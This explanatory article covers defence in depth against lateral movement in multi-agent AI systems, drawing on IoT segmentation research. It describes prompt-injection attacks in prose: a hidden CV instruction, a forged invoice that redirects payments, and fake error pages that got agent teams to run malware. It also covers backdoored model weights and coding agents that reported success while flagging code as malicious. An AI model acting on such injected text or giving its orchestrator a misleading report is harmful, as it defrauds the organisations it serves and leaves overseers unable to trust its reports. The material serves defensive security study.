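# Defence in depth against lateral movement in networks of AI agents

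## What do lateral movement and defence in depth mean for AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools and acting on the results. It is part of a larger system that also includes the programs connecting the model to mail, databases or payments, notes kept between tasks, passwords and access tokens, and often other agents that share the work. An attacker who takes over one part may be able to use it to reach the others. Security engineers call this lateral movement. They usually counter it with defence in depth, which means arranging several different defences so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the next. Engineers who protect Internet of Things (IoT) devices, such as cameras and industrial sensors, order those defences by the stages of a device's life in a network, from before it joins until it leaves. Whether the same approach suits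 agents depends a good deal on what the parts of an agent system are and what travels between them.

### The parts of an agent system

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, describes an agent's work as a loop around such a model. The agent parses a request, retrieves relevant information, reasons about it, makes a plan, selects an action, carries it out, observes the result and reviews its own output, repeating the loop if the task needs it. Simple agents skip some of these stages. Memory and the interface to tools sit outside the loop and persist from one pass to the next. So does the channel that carries messages between agents when several of them divide a task. In the most common multi-agent design in the survey, a planner breaks the task up and other agents execute the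 pieces. The agent or program that divides the task and directs the others is called the orchestrator.

A tool server is a program that offers an agent functions such as searching mail or querying a database. Many tool servers now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to them. Anthropic's reason for the standard, given in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), was that every new data source needed its own custom connection. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) describe a typical exchange in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. The application the user sees, called the host, contains a client that asks the server for a list of available tools. The model picks a tool and fills in its arguments, and the client sends the call. The server then runs the tool and returns a result, which goes into the text the model reads.

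The release notes for the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) include a sample call containing a tool name ("search"), one argument ("otters"), and a few lines that identify the client and the protocol version. Earlier versions opened a session with a handshake, but each request is now self-contained. If a server needs to track something between calls, the maintainers recommend that it issue a reference for the model to pass back as an argument, so this tracking also relies on the model's text.

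Network connections, credentials and text therefore pass between the parts. A connection determines whether one component can reach another, a credential determines what it may do there, and text largely determines what an agent does with that access. Engineers have decades of practice using firewalls and login systems to manage connections and credentials, but text is a newer problem.

### An invoice system

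A company might pay its suppliers through a small group of agents. A mail-reading agent opens messages in the accounts mailbox, picks out the invoices, and writes each one's supplier, amount and bank account number into a shared memory. A planning agent, the orchestrator, takes instructions from the finance staff and reads the invoice details from the shared memory. It looks up the matching purchase order through a database tool server. If the invoice and the order agree, it calls a payment tool server, which instructs the bank to pay.

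| Component | What it may reach | Its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Mail-reading agent | Mailbox, shared memory, planning agent | Reads mail; reads and writes notes; sends messages to the planning agent |
| Planning agent | Mail-reading agent, shared memory, both tool servers | Assigns work; reads and writes notes; reads and changes supplier records; orders payments up to €10,000 without a person's approval |
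| Shared memory | Nothing | Stores notes and returns them to either agent |
| Database tool server | Supplier database | Holds the database password; accepts calls that carry the planning agent's token |
| Payment tool server | The bank | Holds the bank credential; accepts calls that carry the planning agent's token |

Anyone can send a message to the mailbox, so the mail-reading agent is the component most exposed to strangers. For that reason, it has no connection to the payment server and no token for it. But the planning agent, which can make payments, reads what the mail-reading agent writes, so a malicious message could still lead to a payment.

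The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, describes a similar scenario. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. The agencies present this as an illustration, not as a reported incident.

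### Lateral movement

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, defines lateral movement as the techniques that adversaries use to enter and control remote systems on a network. An intruder typically explores the network to find the target, then moves through several systems and accounts to reach it. Some intruders install their own remote-access tools, while others use legitimate credentials and the software already present, which is harder to notice.

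Several techniques in the catalogue have close counterparts in the invoice system. An attacker who steals an application access token can skip the login and use a service directly. With the planning agent's token, they could call the payment server without involving any model. In internal spearphishing, an intruder uses one employee's account to send a deceptive message to a colleague who trusts the sender. A compromised mail-reading agent could deceive the planning agent in the same way. Attackers also taint shared content by planting malicious code in a file on a shared drive and waiting for somebody to open it. They could similarly plant malicious content in the shared memory and wait for an agent to read it.

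The fit is not perfect, though. A tainted file contains a program, script or exploit code that the victim's computer has to run, whereas a tainted note in shared memory need contain only a sentence. The attacker also does not have to control the planning agent in the catalogue's sense, by logging in to it or running code on it. The agent can run exactly as its developers built it and still act on the attacker's wording. For agents, then, lateral movement has to include every step from one compromised component to another inside the same network, whether the attacker uses a stolen token, a software flaw or a line of text.

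Researchers have measured some of these routes much better than others. Shahriar and colleagues found that attack benchmarks concentrate on user queries and tool responses and largely neglect messages between agents, the channel that matters most for lateral movement. This makes the existing experiments on how a compromise spreads more important.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In a prompt injection, someone places text in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so.

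David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to warn against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, a comparison that comes naturally to web developers. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as the name box on a web form. Developers can prevent this by sending the query and the data separately, so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a small chunk of text, from all the text so far, which includes both the developer's instructions and the stranger's CV. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, mark out untrusted passages, or scan for attacks. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix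 the vulnerability.

Suppose the accounts mailbox receives an emailed invoice with a remark that the supplier has changed banks, so its record needs updating before payment. The mail-reading agent copies the remark into its note. The planning agent reads the note, changes the supplier record, and orders the payment. The payment server receives a well-formed call, with a valid token, from the right component.

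Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy. Someone who lacks the authority to do something gets a component that legitimately has it to act for them. Programmers can usually fix this in ordinary software, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that designers should focus on limiting what a confused model can do. David C also passes on a rule of thumb, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing somebody's text should have only that person's privileges. The mail-reading agent comes fairly close to following this rule, but the planning agent breaks it because it reads the same stranger's words second-hand while holding a token for the payment server.

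### Where an attack can start

An attacker who injects text controls only that text. Errico and colleagues, who work for companies that sell security and MCP products, describe such attackers as having no direct access to the agent but being able to write in places it reads, such as support tickets, emails, calendar events and shared documents. The model and all the software around it remain intact. The effect lasts as long as the text stays in the model's input, which may be a single task, or months if the text gets into shared memory, but deleting the text removes the cause.

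A hostile tool server runs the attacker's code. The attacker either publishes a malicious server or takes over and alters one that people already use. Errico and colleagues cite an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that sent users' messages as requested but silently copied every one to the attackers. The attack did not require misleading a model. A hostile server can also put text for the model to read in its results and tool descriptions, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. In the invoice system, a hostile database server could return a forged purchase order to match a forged invoice. The planning agent would compare the two correctly and find that they agreed.

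The remaining possibility is that someone has tampered with the model, either by altering its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, or by planting examples in the training data. A planning agent built on such a model might handle thousands of invoices correctly and then approve any invoice that contains a particular harmless-looking phrase. A mail filter would find no suspicious instruction. Clearing the agent's memory would not help either, because a restart loads the same weights. Any other agent running on that model has the same fault. The six agencies mention poisoned training data and model manipulation only in passing, and most of their advice concerns the software around the model.

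Errico and colleagues also describe a case with no attacker, in which an agent pursuing its task combines permitted actions in a harmful way, for instance by exposing a password while debugging. This is not lateral movement, because nobody is moving through the system, but many of the same restrictions would limit the damage.

### Defence in depth

The practical reason for having more than one kind of defence is that each kind addresses only some attacks. Screening a company's incoming mail gives some protection against injected text but none against altered weights. Inspecting every tool server before installing it doesn't stop the next fraudulent email from arriving.

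The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *defense-in-depth* glossary entry, defines the term as a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to set up varied barriers across the layers of an organisation. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, say that the measures should be layered, varied and redundant, so that when an attacker circumvents one, others remain to counter or detect the intrusion. Variety matters as much as number, because two filters built on the same model may well miss the same email. That would be a common-cause failure, in which several defences fail at once for one shared reason.

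Zhang and colleagues favour defence in depth for agents because no existing defence comes with a formal guarantee. They combine it with three principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Least privilege means that a component has only the rights its task requires, and loses any extra rights once the task is done. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access, not just the first. Between agents, this means passing each interaction through a point that can check or refuse it. Psychological acceptability means that security measures should not make a system much harder to use, because people tend to disable burdensome measures or never adopt them.

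In the invoice system, the company might filter incoming mail, have the payment server compare the account number with the supplier's record, require a person's approval above €10,000, and log every call for staff to review. How much protection these four layers provide depends on what each one relies on. In the attack described earlier, the planning agent changed the supplier record before it ordered the payment, so the account numbers would have matched. This check is useful only if the agent that requests payments cannot also edit the record.

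### Perimeters and zero trust

The older alternative is a single strong boundary. Staff and machines prove who they are at the edge of the network and then have broad access inside it. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) object in *Zero Trust Architecture*, the standard American reference on the subject, that nothing hinders attackers' lateral movement once they breach the perimeter. An invoice system built this way would have a firewall and a good mail filter, but every component behind them would accept whatever the others sent.

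Zero trust is the principle that a component's location is not a reason to trust it. Designers assume that an attacker is already inside the system. Each request for a resource goes to a policy decision point, which allows or refuses it, and a policy enforcement point then opens or closes the connection. The decision can depend on the requester's identity, the state of its software, the time, and whether the behaviour is unusual. Rose and colleagues use the term "implicit trust zone" for the area beyond an enforcement point, where the system trusts everything that passed the last check. Their example is an airport, where staff screen passengers at a security checkpoint and then trust everyone in the boarding area. Zero trust shrinks these zones by moving the checks closer to each resource. One way to do this is segmentation, which divides a system into parts and restricts the connections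 between them. Micro-segmentation does this for each component.

Zero trust is a rule about granting access and defence in depth is a way of combining defences, so a company can use both. Zero trust can supply several of the layers: a separate identity for each agent, a fresh decision on each call, narrow segments and continuous monitoring. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend all of these alongside defence in depth. In one of their scenarios, a customer-support agent checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling component exploits the stale approvals to reach account-management functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking every request, together with proper segmentation, would have impeded the attacker. The current version of the Model Context Protocol makes such checks somewhat easier, since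 each call over HTTP now names its method and tool in a header, and a gateway can authorise the call without parsing the rest.

Zero trust does much less to stop a component from misusing access it rightly has. As SecurityWeek pointed out in its coverage of the NIST document, an insider with valid credentials can still reach everything those credentials allow. A planning agent that has acted on a fraudulent email is in the same position. Its token is genuine, and it is allowed to call the payment tool. The only thing wrong with the request is the account number in the call's arguments. A policy that considered behaviour could flag a payment to an account the company had never used, but it would also flag the first payment to every supplier that really had changed banks.

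## What does the IoT life-cycle model prescribe, and how well has it worked?

In 2016, malware called Mirai took control of large numbers of cameras, video recorders, printers and routers, many of which still had their factory passwords. According to *Consumer, Commercial and Industrial IoT (In)Security* (2021), the attack scanned internet addresses for such devices, tried likely passwords on each one, and installed the malware wherever a password worked. The attackers then used the captured devices to flood companies' networks with traffic. Mirai has since split into thousands of variants. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) cites a study of 39 of them, which compete for the same devices and reinfect them. Removing the malware is therefore of little use if the password stays the same.

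A better password keeps a stranger out of one camera, but it doesn't protect the other devices in the building or any added later. *Risk and Threat Mitigation Techniques in Internet of Things (IoT) Environments* (Salayma, 2023) reviews defences that slow an attack's spread from device to device, and arranges them by the stages of a device's life in a network.

### Two questions and six stages

Salayma starts by asking how devices can join, work in and leave a network without endangering what is already there, even if a newcomer is infected. The second question is how a healthy newcomer can avoid infection by compromised devices already in the network. Both questions apply to the invoice system, where a new tool server might be hostile to the planning agent, or the planning agent might already be compromised and misuse the new server.

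Most earlier surveys sorted defences by network layer: the sensors, the network that carries their data, and the applications that use it. Salayma rejects this order because it doesn't account for devices joining and leaving, sometimes several times a day. This movement is one of the main reasons attacks spread quickly. An engineer who knows that a defence belongs to the application layer still doesn't know when to apply it, or whether to apply it again when the device comes back. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had already published guidelines that follow a product's life cycle. Salayma objects that they often assume the user controls every device, and that they don't sufficiently address devices that come and go.

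The survey ends with a summary table, which in condensed form looks like this:

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Before a device joins | Hardware and software self-protection; moving target defence (varying a system's configuration so that attackers cannot rely on what they know of it) |
| When it asks to join | Certification |
| While it operates | Gateways that check traffic; intrusion detection; decoys |
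| When an attack occurs | The same as before joining |
| After a compromise | Mapping dependencies; micro-segmentation; programmable networks |
| When it leaves | Diversity; cross-checking of data; recovery of lost data |

The table lists self-protection twice, which is reasonable because a manufacturer builds it in beforehand and it operates during an attack. The placement of micro-segmentation only after a compromise is more awkward, because Salayma's own text describes it as running from the moment a device joins until it disconnects. An engineer who followed the table literally would not start segmenting the network until an incident was under way.

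The last row is the oddest because it lists diversity and data recovery, which keep a system running while some of its parts fail and have little to do with a device's departure. It omits cancelling the device's credentials and wiping its memory. The stages are more useful as a reminder of when to act than as a way to assign each stage its own set of defences.

### Checking a device before it joins

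The first group of defences tries to verify that a device is sound. In remote attestation, the device sends evidence of what is in its memory to a trusted verifier, which compares it with the expected state. Software can run a similar check on itself before a program starts by comparing the program's hash, a short fingerprint, with a stored value. The evidence is more trustworthy when it comes from a protected chip, but these chips add cost and drain power, and cheap devices often lack them. The lightweight hardware designs for attestation that Salayma reviews also do not scale to large numbers of devices, such as fleets of drones.

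Manufacturers can also harden a device by closing unused ports, turning off unnecessary services and fixing known flaws. Salayma cites a study that tested two hardening scripts against Mirai. One repeatedly found and removed the malware on an infected device, and the other changed the device's settings to prevent infection. Both succeeded, but the researchers already knew how Mirai worked.

A device that passes these checks could carry a certificate saying so. Issuing the certificate is fairly easy, but deciding who should issue it and what they should test is hard, and the field has no standard answer to either question. Salayma cites Voas and Laplante, who doubt that security can be certified for something as loosely defined as the IoT, because a general scheme can test only the features that very different devices share. They still conclude that "good enough is better than nothing". Certification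 may work better within one sector, such as consumer devices, although it is slow and expensive for makers with thin profit margins.

Even a good certificate only shows a device's state at its last inspection, and something may have altered the device since. Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Salayma proposes continuously repeating authentication, access control and risk assessment, which implies that checking a device only when it joins the network is not enough.

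Moving target defence addresses the weakness of having many identical devices. If a company installs thousands of the same sensor, an attacker who finds a flaw in one can use it on all of them, and patching them can take a long time. The defender can randomise details of each sensor's software, install several different designs, or keep changing settings such as the port on which a device listens. The idea is established in company networks but tentative in the IoT. A review of the research up to July 2020, which Salayma cites, judged the existing IoT techniques weak. They also require the defender to reconfigure a large mixed network without breaking it, which few people who run one can do.

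### Watching a device at work

Once a device is in operation, the model relies on an intermediary, usually a gateway. The gateway can authenticate each party, translate between protocols and refuse requests. It can also remove private details from sensor data before it leaves a house. A gateway suits small devices that can't do this work themselves, but they use energy contacting it often. Some researchers would instead distribute the access decisions and record the rules on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. Salayma found these researchers' case studies too small to show whether this would work at scale.

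A gateway is also a good place to detect intruders. Signature-based detection compares traffic with known attacks and misses new ones. Anomaly detection models normal behaviour and reports departures from it, which suits devices with few functions but produces many false alarms. A third method checks behaviour against hand-written rules, which produces fewer false alarms but requires keeping the rules up to date. With any of these methods, a detector at the gateway mainly monitors traffic between the devices and the internet. It is less good at detecting traffic between devices, which is what lateral movement produces.

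Honeypots, which are decoys that imitate real devices, help with this. A honeypot has no real work to do, so almost any contact with it is suspicious, and it may also waste an attacker's time. But simple honeypots are easy to recognise, and a badly installed one can attract attackers and make the network less secure. Salayma therefore recommends using them only alongside intrusion detection and firewalls.

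### From a MUD profile to an access rule

Hand-written rules are practical only if somebody knows what each device needs to do. For a single-purpose device, the manufacturer does. Lear, Droms and Romascanu (2019), in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*, set out a way for manufacturers to publish this knowledge in a form that a network can apply automatically. A MUD profile is a machine-readable list of the connections a device needs. One of their examples is a light bulb that has to contact a single online service, through which its owner can control it by phone. It has no reason to contact a printer or the refrigerator. The profile becomes an access rule in five steps:

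1. When the bulb connects, it sends the network a web address, for instance as part of its request for a network address. It can also carry the web address in a digital certificate.
2. The router or switch passes the web address to a program called the MUD manager.
3. The manager downloads the profile from the manufacturer's server and checks its digital signature.
4. The manager replaces general terms in the profile, such as "devices of the same manufacturer", with the actual addresses of such devices on this network.
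5. The manager configures the router or switch to allow the listed connections and refuse all others. Once the bulb disconnects, the network can delete the rule.

A rule can be more precise than a list of contacts. A printer's profile might let any computer send print jobs but let only computers on the local network open the settings page. The method can also quickly shield a device with a known flaw before the manufacturer has a fix ready, or when the manufacturer no longer supports the device.

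In the specification, Lear and colleagues call the profiles suggestions and leave the final decision to whoever runs the network. The profiles are mainly meant to protect the device from others. Protecting others from the device is less certain, because it depends on how the network learns the web address and whether it can verify which device sent it. Without that verification, a compromised device might claim to be a different product with a more permissive profile. The specification also excludes general-purpose computers, because their makers cannot predict what people will do with them. An agent that chooses its own tools presents much the same difficulty.

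### An experiment in a smart home

After detecting a compromise, an operator may want to disconnect the device and perhaps everything it can reach. Salayma warns that disconnecting devices can also do damage. One study in the survey found that some devices stop working properly when they lose contact with distant servers, even though their task is local. An operator should therefore record which parts depend on which before dividing up the network, and quarantine a device only when the benefit exceeds the loss.

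The survey's most concrete evidence for containment is an experiment in *Transparent Microsegmentation in Smart Home IoT Networks* (Osman, Wasicek and colleagues, 2020). They programmed a home gateway to refuse every connection that no rule explicitly allowed. One program identified each new device and scanned it for vulnerabilities, and another assigned it to a segment with devices of similar function. To test the system against Mirai, they emulated a network of more than 28 devices in six functional groups, based on an existing dataset. They compared no segmentation, segmentation by function, and complete isolation of every device. In each case, they scanned the network much as Mirai does to measure what share of the devices it could infect.

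Without segments, the attacker's starting point made no difference. With functional segments, the researchers tried starting from a Belkin camera, a printer and an Amazon Echo speaker. Segmentation cut the attacker's reach from the camera by 65.85%. Much of the remaining reach was due to how they had drawn the segments, since the cameras' segment contained more IoT devices than any other.

Osman and colleagues describe the 65.85% in their abstract as the best case. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the camera gave the attacker the greatest advantage, which would make it the worst of the three starting points for the defender. The figure is for one emulated home and one kind of malware, and it would change with the number of devices in each segment.

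To measure the disruption, the researchers replayed a day of recorded traffic from October 2016 and found that functional segments blocked 2.16% of it. Some of the blocked connections looked suspicious, such as a one-way connection from the printer to a laptop. Others ran between a security camera and a tablet. Someone who bought the camera to watch it on the tablet would consider the system broken, however small the percentage. The gateway can allow exceptions, but somebody has to notice the problem and decide that the connection is safe.

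The researchers also used two published datasets to score networks by the known vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. In a home with eight devices, complete isolation lowered the score from 0.96 to 0.77, but it would also have blocked connections the owner wanted. Separating the printer or the Google Home speaker lowered the score, while separating the Ring doorbell had no effect because it had no known vulnerability an attacker could use. It therefore seems worth finding out which devices are useful to an attacker before deciding what to isolate.

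The number of rules grows quickly with the size of a segment. Osman and colleagues give it as

M = s[n(n + 1) − 2] + 8,

where s is the number of segments and n is the number of devices in each, counting the gateway. A single segment of 100 devices plus the gateway needs 10,308 rules. Ten segments of ten devices each, with the gateway counted in every one, need 1,308. Small segments are therefore easier to manage as well as safer, provided that the devices in different segments seldom need to communicate.

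Keeping the segments up to date is harder. Salayma found little research on redrawing them automatically as threats change. Most of it concerns company networks and relies on elaborate simulations that scale badly. It also copes poorly with devices that join and leave the network, and handling such devices was the reason for adopting the life-cycle model. Salayma adds that researchers have studied how attackers might abuse a programmable network much less than how it can be used in defence.

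### Reaching isolated controllers

Segmentation leaves in place the connections that the work requires, and an attacker may be able to use them. Derbyshire (2025) demonstrated this in *Industrial Ouroboros* with programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other industrial machinery. Derbyshire used one controller to reach the next, whereas earlier attacks on industrial plants had generally treated a controller as the final target.

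The attacker in this study can reach one controller over the network but has no access to the engineers' workstation or the controller's program code. Controllers often exchange data with their neighbours in normal operation, and the attacker can use this built-in function to read and change data in a second controller that is out of direct reach. The second controller might sit behind the first, connect to it only by a serial cable, or be at another site. The attacker can repeat the process to pass through several controllers in a row.

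Derbyshire showed in a laboratory that the method works on the Siemens S7-300, a controller series widely used since the 1990s. The method does not depend on a software flaw that the manufacturer could patch, and it is hard to detect because its traffic resembles normal operation. The demonstration covered only one product family, and other manufacturers' controllers may differ. But it undermines a common assumption in industrial security. Engineers group equipment into zones and control the connections between them, and Derbyshire warns that they may assume a zone is isolated when it still has a working link through a neighbour.

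In the invoice system, the planning agent likewise sits between the mail-reading agent and the payment server. A MUD profile or a micro-segment would allow the planning agent's links to both, because the company needs those links to pay its suppliers.

### Keeping the system running

Some attacks will get through, so the model also includes ways to keep a partly compromised system useful. One is redundancy, in which a spare component takes over when the first breaks down. Because identical spares have the same flaws, Salayma recommends spares of different design, even though a mixed system is more expensive and harder to manage. One study in the survey combined redundancy, diversity and hardening in a model of a water-distribution system and reduced the risk without raising the cost. The gain from such a combination depends on how likely its parts are to fail together.

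Another check is to compare readings from different sensors. A heart monitor and a blood-pressure monitor take related measurements, so a false reading from one may be inconsistent with the other. This requires a reliable record of how the readings normally relate, and that relationship changes when, for example, a patient starts exercising. Some wireless sensors also pick up their neighbours' reports and vote on which neighbours to trust. A compromised sensor can then send false reports about both its own measurement and its neighbours, making it very hard to tell from the data alone which sensor is at fault.

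The survey collects studies of individual techniques, many of them small or simulated. It contains no trial of the whole sequence, from joining to removal, against an attacker trying to get through all of it, so the case for the complete model rests mostly on argument.

### From consumer devices to AI standards

Standards bodies took up the idea of a life cycle by a separate route that began with the UK government's Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security. The code had 13 guidelines, the first of which was to have no default passwords. In February 2019, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published its first specification for consumer IoT devices, which was closely based on the UK code, according to techUK's *ETSI Publish Cyber Security Standard for Consumer IoT*. The specification later became a European Standard, EN 303 645, whose current edition is ETSI's *Cyber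 Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024).

EN 303 645 is organised by topic, such as software updates, secure communication and the deletion of personal data, rather than by life-cycle stage. Its stated aim is to prevent elementary attacks on basic design weaknesses, and it does not focus on sophisticated or prolonged attacks. Mirai's use of factory passwords was an elementary attack of this kind.

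*Security Best Practices* (Barrera, Bellman and van Oorschot, 2022) assigned each of the 13 British guidelines to one or more of four phases in a device's life: creation, installation, use and decommissioning. All 13 belonged to creation, three also belonged to use, and none belonged to installation or decommissioning. Even the guideline on making personal data easy to delete belonged to creation, because the manufacturer has to design that feature in advance.

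Barrera and colleagues also examined 1,013 pieces of IoT security advice from 69 documents and found that 68% were not actionable, usually because they described a desired result without saying how to achieve it. Of the actionable advice, 73% concerned development. Focusing on manufacturers makes sense because flaws are harder to fix after a device is sold, but it leaves network operators with little advice on handling an intruder who is already inside.

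The UK government wrote a separate voluntary code for AI, the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, and ETSI again built on it. ETSI also credits earlier guidelines from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (*A world first*, 2026). It published the result as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. After a formal vote and consultation with national standards bodies, it adopted a revised version as a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting standards. ETSI says the standard supports the security provisions of the EU's AI Act, but a separate European committee is writing the standards that will underpin the Act.

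ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) does follow a life cycle, with 13 principles in five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Nine of the 13 fall in the first two phases, so the emphasis is still on the maker. Several provisions resemble defences in Salayma's survey. Organisations must keep an inventory of their AI assets and the connections between them, grant a system only the permissions its function requires, and log what systems and users do. Developers who share parts of a model must publish hashes so that recipients can verify them. At the end of life, organisations must securely delete data and configuration details, a requirement that goes further than Salayma's last row.

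However, Salayma's life cycle follows a component as it enters and leaves a network of other components, any of which may be compromised, while ETSI's follows one AI system from design to disposal. The standard's closest equivalent to a check on joining is a requirement to assess the risks of external components. It also requires a plan for managing incidents and recommends that organisations be able to restore a known good state. It does not specifically require dividing a running system into segments or disconnecting a compromised component, although an organisation could include both in its plan.

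## How does a compromise spread from one component to another?

The Mirai malware spread only by guessing the passwords of devices it could reach. An attacker inside an agent system can use similar methods, but may also reach the next component by writing text for it to read, or by inducing an agent to use its access on the attacker's behalf.

### Three routes

The conventional route is through the network. The attacker finds a service that accepts connections from the compromised component, then exploits a flaw in that service or logs in with a stolen credential. In the invoice system, an intruder running code on the database server could copy the planning agent's token from an incoming call and use it to order payments, because the payment server accepts the same token. Ordinary network defences apply against this route.

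A compromise can spread through text when one component treats another's output as an instruction. A compromised agent sends messages to other agents and writes to shared memory as part of its job, so the attacker doesn't need to break into either. Chu (2026) warns in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that one compromised agent can take over a whole network this way if the agents trust one another.

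The remaining route is delegated authority. The attacker tricks a confused deputy, such as the planning agent in the invoice fraud, into using access that it legitimately holds and the attacker lacks. Schneider (2026) argues in *AI agents as attack pivots* that agents connect otherwise isolated systems, so an attacker can cross between them without a new network path or a stolen credential.

One attack can use several routes. The fraudulent invoice relies on text to reach the planning agent and on the agent's authority to reach the bank. Distinguishing the routes still matters because they need different remedies. Replacing a stolen token shuts out an intruder who depends on it, but does not stop a planning agent from reading the attacker's note again.

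Malicious text and software can also spread between organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes "social" propagation, which exploits an agent's default trust in what other agents send, from propagation through shared infrastructure. That infrastructure could be a dataset used to train the model behind many agents, or a public tool registry, where a poisoned tool description can reach every agent that consults it. A company that vets its own agents carefully may therefore still be exposed through something it doesn't own.

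### From email worms to hijacked teams

In 2024, researchers used two self-copying prompts to show that a compromise can spread through text. In March, Morris II spread through a simulated company email system by getting AI email assistants to copy it into outgoing messages, where other assistants read it and did the same. In October, Prompt Infection spread between the agents of a single system. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) reports that Prompt Infection led systems running on GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time.

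Triedman and colleagues tested whether a single malicious web page that doesn't copy itself could make a team of agents run an attacker's program. They used three open-source frameworks for building such teams: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although Crew AI worked only with the OpenAI models. A typical AutoGen team had an orchestrator, agents that read files and web pages, an agent that wrote code and another that ran it.

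In the main experiment, the user asks the team to look at a web page. The page contains a false error message that leads the team to download and run a file to see the content. The browsing agent reports the error, and the orchestrator tries to solve the problem by directing another agent to run the file, which the browsing agent could not have run itself. The program would have given the attacker remote control of the computer, but the researchers altered the last step so that it only recorded a success.

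They ran each combination of framework, model, error message and user request ten times. Averaged across models, the teams ran the hostile program in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the orchestrator. A simple average of the rates for each model is between 49% and 77%, so the published averages presumably give some models more weight. The rates varied more between individual combinations. An AutoGen team using GPT-4o-mini, with agents taking turns in a fixed order, ran the program every time, while MetaGPT with Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 2% of runs.

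Teams running on GPT-4o never ran the malicious program when a user directly asked for it, and they refused outright 72% of the time. They ran it in 58% to 90% of runs when the request came through the web page. Wording alone doesn't explain the difference, since three older prompt-injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of runs where the researchers tried them.

Triedman and colleagues attribute the result to the kind of message the attack imitates. Agents exchange status reports about what failed and what to try next, as well as the content a user wants. The orchestrator needs these reports to recover from genuine errors. An agent that passes on a fake error report becomes a confused deputy, because the attacker's text now looks like a report from a trusted agent.

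A refusal by one agent did not always stop the others. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent declined to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and the code-running agent executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and put warnings beside the code, but reported success to the orchestrator. The warnings never reached the orchestrator, so they did not stop it from ordering the coding agent to run the program.

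All four models are long out of date, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a current team would fail. The mechanism is likely to last longer, because an orchestrator that ignored error reports would be much less useful.

### When the request comes from another agent

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compared how 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, responded to a command to install malware when it came from different sources. The researchers gave the models access to a computer's command line and tested each one in three ways. In the first test, the user gave the command. In the second, the command was in hidden text in a document that the agent retrieved while answering an innocent question. In the third, an agent without command-line access read the document and passed the command to a second agent that had it.

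The researchers wrote six versions of the malicious prompt and ran each one up to three times. They called a model vulnerable if any run succeeded. By that measure, 100% of the models were vulnerable to a request from another agent, a figure that is easy to misread as the success rate of the attack. Their detailed results also make it possible to count how many of the 108 pairings of model and prompt worked:

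| Source of the command | Vulnerable models | Successful pairings |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

Overall, the models' compliance differed only modestly between prompts from a user and prompts from another agent. The difference was large only for the models that resisted users best. Llama 4 refused all six prompts from a user but carried out four when they came through another agent. The number carried out rose from two to five for Claude Opus 4, from one to four for Claude Sonnet 4, and from three to five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five other models, including Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1-mini, complied slightly less often with another agent than with a user. A company that chose its model because it reliably refused users would therefore take the greatest risk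 by assuming that it would refuse other agents as reliably.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents and apply weaker safety rules to them. Their design doesn't quite isolate that cause, because it changed more than the sender. The second agent received the command without the insistent text that surrounded it in the other set-ups. Its standing instructions also said that other agents would call on it to complete operations. It may have complied because the request looked like its ordinary work, and it might have done the same for a human if its instructions had given a human that role.

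In a smaller test with three of the models, the researchers replaced the command line with a tool for checking whether a network address responds, and attached a second, hostile command to the address. The attack worked when the request came from a user or a document, but when it came through another agent, all three models picked out the address and dropped the hostile command. When the tool was instead a file-search program that has an option for running commands, the attack between agents succeeded again with all three. A tool's name and purpose are evidently a poor guide to what an attacker can do with it.

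### Spread over several hops

The 2025 experiments mostly measured one or two steps of an attack's spread. Later work has followed attacks through more steps, but with newer models and different set-ups, so it extends the earlier findings more than it replicates them.

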